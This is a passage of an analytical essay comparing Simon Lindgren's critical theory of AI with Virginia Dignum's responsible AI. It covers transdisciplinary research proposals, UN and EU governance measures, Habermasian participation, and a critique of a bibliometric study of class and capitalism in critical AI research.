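Lindgren and Dignum's example of solutionism is a city that uses AI to manage its traffic lights without considering how to have fewer cars on the road at rush hour. A city can do both, and better traffic lights are worth having in the meantime. The example supports their point only if work on the lights takes attention or money away from reducing the number of cars, or if smoother traffic attracts more drivers.

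The second guideline seems too broad. Reviewers would have to ask why a mathematician proving a theorem about learning algorithms had not involved anyone from another field, and researchers would soon start listing sociologists on their applications in name only. The third is risky. Dignum and colleagues consider the public's reception of research more important than citations, but the public has often responded very well to AI hype.

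They are more convincing about careers. Each discipline judges research by its own methods, so a project that has to invent a method may satisfy nobody. Publications spread over many journals can also lower a researcher's h-index, the largest number h such that h of their publications have at least h citations each. Dignum and colleagues add that the real results often appear only after five to ten years, when a new research community has formed. A young researcher on a three-year contract can't wait that long. A ten-year study of one AI system would also probably outlast the system, although a study of why people give up on a benefit would go out of date more slowly.

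Umeå University's *TAIGA Seminar on Critical Theory and AI with Simon Lindgren* (2025) announced a May 2025 talk by Lindgren on how critical theory could give researchers from different fields common ground when they design transdisciplinary studies. The organisers hoped that a shared theoretical orientation would help people handle their differences without standardising the disciplines. This could complement the agonistic model, because people argue more productively when they agree on what they are arguing about. But critical theory comes from the social sciences and humanities, and a computer scientist who has to accept it before the discussion starts may feel that sociology has become the dominant discipline.

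The World Economic Forum's October 2025 article *Designing AI for humanity* also recommends conflict between disciplines. It warns mainly of "disciplinary blindness", when specialists see the risks in their own area and miss those in another. For instance, medical researchers may see the lives AI can save, while climate scientists see the electricity and water it uses. The article calls for room for debate "and eventual negotiation", a culture of challenge, and a new kind of expert who can translate between disciplines.

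One of the article's examples is diesel cars, whose promoters failed to consider the effects on health even though evidence on respiratory illness already existed. If so, there may have been nobody with the power to act on the evidence, and a livelier debate would not necessarily have changed that. The article is also mostly about writing better prompts for AI, such as adding concern for human life to an instruction to cure cancer. Debate about prompts begins after someone has answered yes to Question Zero.

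### Objections to the proposal

An institution may invite social scientists only to make a finished decision look respectable. If the welfare office has signed the contract before the sociologist arrives, she can improve the leaflet for claimants but probably can't stop the purchase. Dignum and colleagues propose involving her while the problem is still open. Tucker (2026), in *Question Zero for Explainability and Vice Versa*, similarly argues that starting with the question makes explaining an AI system a requirement throughout its life, not just a narrow compliance task.

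Arriving early is no guarantee, though. The AI Policy Lab has developed a self-assessment tool for organisations, which participants tried at Umeå University's *Responsible AI Self-assessment Workshop* (2025). An honest manager could learn a lot from such a tool, but a manager who has already chosen AI can give answers that support that choice. A stronger safeguard would be to let someone outside the project stop it, or at least publish their objections.

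Constant disagreement could also prevent any decision. Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, defends friction between disciplines but concedes that too much of it "can bring havoc". The World Economic Forum article proposes negotiation and expert facilitators, and Dignum and colleagues want conflict to become part of the collaboration. These proposals don't specify who decides when negotiation fails. In a public agency, the people who answer to voters should decide, and researchers can help them without agreeing with each other. The researchers can report that the model accurately predicts exits from benefits, but that they disagree about whether such exits are good. The old procedure continues in the meantime, so a long delay is also a choice that benefits some people and harms others.

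Mussgnug objects that when researchers import ethical standards from education or medicine into "applied AI", they treat it as a separate field that did not already have to follow those standards. Developers can then regard them as optional. He says this happened with AI in schools, where critics urged developers to adopt educational researchers' methods for checking measurements. Many did, partly to make their field look legitimate, but they often kept only what they could turn into statistical tests and neglected wider questions about learning, surveillance and teachers' discretion.

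One of his remedies is to treat AI as a tool within existing fields. An economist who runs a computer simulation is still doing economics and has to meet its standards. On this view, the welfare office's software would be part of social work from the beginning, so the rules of social work would already apply to it.

Dignum and colleagues have a partial answer. Mussgnug also uses Barry and Born's categories, and he places the work he criticises in the mode where one discipline serves another, which they reject too. But their fifth guideline supports researchers who belong to no discipline, which could create the unregulated territory he worries about. He wants developers to obey the standards of established fields, while they want researchers to contest such standards. He seems right when those standards protect people, as informed consent does in medicine. But outsiders should be free to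 challenge a field's poor practices, such as the fixed categories some welfare offices use.

### Does it lead to better systems?

The evidence is thin. Dignum and colleagues rely on earlier scholarship and their own "lived experience", and do not compare the results of different kinds of project. In *Lessons from the Edges of Interdisciplinarity*, Carter, Stone-Jovicich and colleagues (2025) explored what helps and hinders AI researchers and social scientists who work together, but such reflections cannot show whether the collaborators' products were better than other people's. In 2026, the organisers of HHAI's Question Zero workshop were still asking for case studies of failed and successful deployments.

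The correction of the health screening algorithm is better evidence, and it supports using social-scientific knowledge about measurement. It does little to show whether a permanent multidisciplinary team would have noticed the mistake earlier, or whether agonistic debate would have helped.

Technology also does not always seem to be the main obstacle. In Uppsala University's *AI crash not here yet* (2026), Pär Ågerfalk, a professor of computer and systems science, observes that many Swedish organisations invest in AI without seeing significant effects, and blames the way they use it. He says pilot projects can show that the technology works but rarely lead to real change. People who study organisations could help with that. But Ågerfalk worries that AI will never become a natural part of operations, so his argument also suits a government that wants agencies to use more AI.

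A proper test would recruit agencies planning similar AI projects and randomly assign half of them to begin with Question Zero and a mixed team that can stop the project. Researchers could then compare costs, errors and successful appeals over several years. They would also have to follow the agencies that decided against AI and find out whether claimants there were better off with a shorter form than they would have been with the software.

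## Where critical theory and responsible AI agree and conflict

Lindgren and Dignum agree that people shape AI and could shape it differently. To explain the harm AI does, Lindgren mostly asks who owns the technology and whose power it supports, while Dignum asks who is accountable for a system and which rules they have to follow.

### Lindgren's critical theory of AI

Lindgren, in *Critical Theory of AI* (published by Polity in October 2023 but often dated 2024), wants researchers to study AI in terms of power and conflict. He lectured on the book in May 2023 at Umeå University, which had a professor of responsible AI. The university's announcement, *Critical Theory of AI* (2023), warned that social analysis of AI was at risk of shrinking to "ethics", "responsibility" and "fairness". It acknowledged that these issues are important but objected to discussing them from an "AI first" perspective.

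To avoid putting AI first, Lindgren treats it as an assemblage, a collection of very different things that act together. It includes machines, the people who build and use them, the institutions that pay for them, and the ideas that make them seem sensible. In *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023), a review of the book, Ove Christensen explains this with the sociologist Bruno Latour's example that a gunman is more than a gun plus a man. Likewise, a bank's scoring model is part of an assemblage that includes managers' profit targets, credit laws and customers' belief that a computer is fairer than a clerk. A cooperative owned by its borrowers could run the same code with quite different results.

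The book has one chapter on ideology behind AI and another on ideology within it. Ideology behind AI includes the belief that history moves forward as people invent new technologies. Ideology within AI consists of the values in the systems themselves. The bank's model, for instance, may learn from forty years of lending and rate single women as higher risks because the old managers were prejudiced against them. Lindgren considers AI conservative in this sense, and Christensen quotes him as writing that the technology industry "has always tended to serve existing power relations".

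Some of the harms in Christensen's account have little to do with how well a model works. Workers in poor countries correct the output of image recognition programs for low pay, and platforms turn the jobs of couriers and taxi drivers into separate tasks with few rights. These people would benefit from better wages, not from a less biased image classifier.

Lindgren is less convincing where he draws on Yarden Katz, who argues that AI is a "technology of whiteness" because it serves white supremacy. If the claim is about AI as such, it conflicts with an example in Lindgren's Handbook, the speech recognition model that Māori speakers made to revive their language.

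According to Rudolph, Lindgren writes in the Handbook's introduction that critical researchers may find "ethical AI" and Dignum's field, "responsible AI", insufficiently critical, but that the real challenge for critical theory is to improve AI ethics, not simply to criticise it. This is a demanding standard for critical theorists. They can show that a bank's fairness rule protects the bank without proposing another rule, but to improve the rule they have to say what should replace it.

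### Dignum's responsible AI

In *The AI Paradox* (2026), a blog post with the same title as her book, Dignum writes that efficiency increases the need for responsibility. Arithmetic supports her claim. A bank that handles ten applications a day and wrongly refuses 1% of applicants makes one such mistake every ten days. If it automates the work and handles 10,000 a day at the same error rate, it makes 100 mistakes a day and needs a much better appeals office.

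Much of Dignum's recent work is building institutions that bring many disciplines and regions into AI governance. In October 2023, the United Nations appointed her to its AI advisory body, which had 39 members from around the world. Umeå University launched the AI Policy Lab in January 2024.

In June 2025, the lab and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, launched a research agenda at a UN forum on internet governance. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the aim as evidence-based governance that serves society's needs rather than purely economic interests. The agenda, *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* (Dignum, Régis and colleagues, 2025), came out of a summit in Stockholm and has 30 authors. They write that policy often relies on data but "equally values critical theoretical insights". Lindgren is not one of them, so at least on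 paper Dignum has included critical theory without him. Dignum's *The AI Paradox* also has separate chapters on justice, regulation and power.

Lindgren and Dignum still differ over agency. In Christensen's account, Lindgren holds that technologies can act and influence their surroundings, although they do not determine what society becomes. Dignum assigns responsibility to people and organisations. According to Rudolph's description of their Handbook chapter, Kajava and Sawhney would stop using words such as "agency" and "autonomy" for AI and concentrate on the people who create, deploy and oversee it. On this point they are closer to Dignum than to Lindgren, who edited the Handbook.

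Responsible AI and critical theory can each supply something the other lacks. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, responsible AI can help a court identify a person or organisation to hold liable, which the court needs because it cannot order an assemblage to pay damages. Critical theory can help the court understand how the whole bank works, and the court may then find that the engineer who wrote the model had much less influence than the manager who set the lending target.

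### Do better rules leave the source of harm in place?

A critical theorist could put the case against responsible AI as follows:

1. AI's main harms come from who owns it and from the power that ownership gives them.
2. Responsible AI changes how organisations design and use systems, but not who owns them.
3. Responsible AI therefore leaves the main source of harm in place.

Several critics make similar arguments. In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) warns that fairness work becomes bug fixing for industry unless it confronts profit and accumulation, and he wants ethicists to ally with critical theorists. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) quote a Handbook chapter by Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts, who call responsible AI "primarily a technical solution to technosocial problems".

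That description fits a company that adds a fairness test to its software, but not Dignum's work on law and international institutions. The second premise has the same weakness, because laws determine who may own what. A competition authority can make a company sell a division, and a parliament can pay for public data centres or give employees a vote on automation. If voters choose such laws, the laws change who holds power, and nothing in responsible AI prevents Dignum from supporting them.

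The first premise is also too general. The biased health screening algorithm did harm because of a measurement mistake. A publicly owned hospital could have made the same mistake, and engineers could correct it without any change of owner. But the unequal spending behind the bias had a different cause, and the critics have a point about that.

The critics can still reply that powerful companies help to write the laws. According to Rudolph's summary, Peter Bloom, another contributor to the Handbook, complains that current AI regulation leaves Big Tech "virtually unscathed". If he is right, law could redistribute power but is unlikely to.

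A UN measure that Dignum has worked on is a useful test of where critical theory and responsible AI agree and conflict. In 2024 the UN advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) then answered a UN questionnaire about how the two should work. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

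The measure does almost nothing to change ownership. The panel cannot fine a company, take away its chips or make it hand over its data. Industry was also well represented in the body that proposed the panel, so a critical theorist would expect that body to recommend reports rather than enforcement. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and executives of OpenAI and Microsoft were members.

The measure could still affect power, because governments learn much of what they know about advanced AI from the companies that sell it. A minister in a country without a large AI company would be better placed to negotiate with an independent account of what a system can do and how often it fails. Lindgren has his own reason to take this seriously, since he shares the French philosopher Michel Foucault's view that knowledge and power are inseparable. On that view, whoever establishes the accepted truth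 about AI already has some power over it.

The record of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has published assessments since 1990, suggests how much the UN panel on AI can achieve. The climate panel's reports helped governments agree on limits to global warming. But oil companies kept their reserves, and the world emits more carbon dioxide now than it did in 1990. The AI panel will probably give governments better arguments, but governments may not use them.

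Binding law can do more, but governments can also weaken it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it also banned apps that produce fake nude pictures of people. Rachele Carli, Tatjana Titareva and Dignum ask whether the amendment is "simplification or dilution" in a paper listed on the AI Policy Lab's page *Pioneering Research in and for AI Policy*.

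Both sides can use this example. The delay gives companies more time before the duties apply, much as the critics would predict. The ban is a better example for Dignum because it prohibits a whole line of business instead of requiring more careful design.

### Habermas as a bridge

Dignum could probably accept one proposal in Lindgren's book. It comes from Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve of it as a participant in a practical discussion. Lindgren applies this to AI and argues, in a passage that Christensen quotes, that the moral basis of an algorithmic system has to come from the "practical participation" of the people the system affects.

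Dignum has made a similar but weaker demand, that developers hear from marginalised people before they build. Developers can meet it and still ignore what they hear. Under Habermas's test, a good objection from the people affected is enough to make a rule invalid.

The test may be too strict to give an answer. In the earlier credit example, low-risk people in group A who lose their loans under the equal rule can reasonably object. If the bank approves only low-risk applicants, people in group B can object that they are refused loans because of employers' past discrimination. If neither rule wins everyone's approval, the bank still has to decide who gets a loan. The discussion might at least turn to insecure jobs, as Lindgren would want.

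The number of people affected is another difficulty. A bank can invite some of its customers to a meeting, but a chatbot available in most countries affects far more people than could take part in one discussion, so somebody has to choose representatives for them. Habermas's wording allows for approval that people *could* give, so the organisers may also be tempted to imagine that approval instead of asking for it.

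Christensen objects to how Lindgren combines theories. Habermas trusts that people who reason together can reach a shared truth, but Foucault and the other post-structuralists Lindgren relies on reject that kind of reason. As a result, "discourse" changes meaning between Lindgren's analysis and his solution, from Foucault's sense of a way of speaking and acting in which power is always present to Habermas's sense of a conversation in which the better argument should win. Christensen finds the same problem with "ideology", which Lindgren uses both for the values that circulate with power and, in a Marxist sense, for false beliefs that deceive citizens. He still considers Lindgren's book very good.

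The objection is sound as far as the theories go. If power shapes every conversation, an agreement between a bank and its customers is also a product of power, and Lindgren cannot treat it as a neutral standard. He could make the more modest claim that some discussions are less one-sided than others. Foucault's methods would help him notice that the bank wrote the agenda or that no refused applicants came to the meeting. But to call either of these a defect, he needs some idea of a fairer discussion, which he has to get from Habermas or someone like him. So the combination can work in practice if Lindgren gives up some of Foucault's scepticism.

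The philosopher Rosalie Waelen connects the two traditions from the side of ethics. She reviewed Lindgren's book in *AI & Society* in 2025 and wrote a chapter for his Handbook (University of Bonn, *Dr Rosalie Waelen*, 2025). In the chapter, *A critical approach to AI ethics*, Waelen (2023) argues that AI ethics resembles critical theory because both diagnose a problem and seek a way to make people freer. AI ethicists identify what is morally at stake in a technology and how to improve it, so that it "empowers rather than controls us". Her doctoral thesis analyses the usual principles of AI ethics as matters of power. Waelen records that Dignum sat on the thesis committee, though that does not mean Dignum agreed with the thesis.

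If Waelen is right, Lindgren's complaint applies only to shallow ethics. A right to an explanation, for example, limits what a bank can do to its customers, so it is already about power. But her comparison does not answer his objection to the "AI first" habit. An ethicist who asks how to improve a technology has usually accepted that it should exist, and would have to begin with Question Zero to avoid that assumption.

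### Class and capitalism in critical research

The argument about ownership would be easier to settle if researchers regularly studied ownership and AI together. Petter Ericson and colleagues investigated how often critical researchers do. Ericson, the lead author, was then a postdoctoral fellow in the Responsible AI group in Dignum's department, so the two traditions are not strictly separate at Umeå.

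On 22 June 2023, they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for records that contained the phrase "critical AI studies" or combined a term for AI with a critical one, such as "feminis\*", "marx\*", "capitalis\*" or "decolonial". The asterisk stands for any ending. The search returned 1,212 records. They checked titles, abstracts and keywords and kept 380, excluding articles such as those that only used AI as a tool or were purely technical. They obtained the full text of 309 and dropped nine that were mainly in other languages, which left 300 texts with about 2.6 million words.

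A program called doc2vec then turned each article into a list of 300 numbers, in such a way that articles with similar language got similar lists. A clustering method sorted the articles into six groups. Two dealt mostly with gender, one with robots and their ethics, and one with bias and fairness in a legal framework. The remaining two, with 95 articles between them, dealt with labour and capital and with surveillance and power. Ericson and colleagues studied these 95 more closely and compared their vocabulary with that of the other 205:

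| Word or part of a word | Average uses per article, the 95 | Average uses per article, the other 205 |
|---|---|---|
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| raci- | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |

They concluded that researchers discuss capitalism and class mainly in a subfield of their own, while gender, race and colonialism appear more widely. The figures support this for capitalism, since about two thirds of all uses of "capitalism" and "capitalist" are in the 95 articles, which make up less than a third of the collection. Words about race are almost evenly spread. The conclusion fits colonialism less well, because words beginning with "coloni-" are more than three times as frequent in the 95.

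Surprisingly, the word "class" is rare in both groups, and the 205 articles contain more than half of its uses. Even these counts may overstate the interest in social class, because in machine learning a "class" is a category, such as "cat" or "dog". The article is also inconsistent about how often "patriarchy" appears. In the text, the word is more frequent in the 95 articles, but in the table it is less than half as frequent there.

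Ericson and colleagues admit that their sampling is partly circular, because a search for "feminis\*" will find many articles about feminism. They reply that they wanted to know to what degree and how these subjects occur, not whether they do. This only partly answers the problem, because the search terms also affect how often the subjects appear. Had they searched for "class", "labour" or "exploitation", which they did not, they might have found many more studies of warehouses and delivery work, and class might have looked less marginal.

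The choice of the 95 also introduces circularity. Ericson and colleagues picked those two clusters partly because words such as "labour" and "capital" stood out in them, so such words were predictably more frequent there. They acknowledge this but find the size of the difference surprising. A supplementary search avoids both circularities. Of 49,254 records on AI in the social sciences, arts and humanities, only 330 (about 0.7%) mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords. The figure is rough because many of those records only use AI as a tool, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for capitalism to be a common theme.

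The avoidance of the word "bias" in the 95 articles is harder to interpret. Ericson and colleagues suggest that researchers who study capitalism may dislike the word because it makes deep injustices look like glitches that engineers can fix. An article about warehouse wages may also simply have less reason to use it.

Lindgren and his co-authors read the titles and abstracts, and some of the articles more closely, and found two kinds of research with opposite weaknesses. Some researchers add theories of race, gender or colonialism to studies of AI systems, but risk letting practical aims crowd out deeper criticism. Others apply Marxist theory to AI, often in depth, but may neglect evidence and practical use. Lindgren's group wants analyses of class and capitalism to become part of mainstream AI research. For the bank, that would mean having the same team measure the model's errors and find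 out who profits from the loans.
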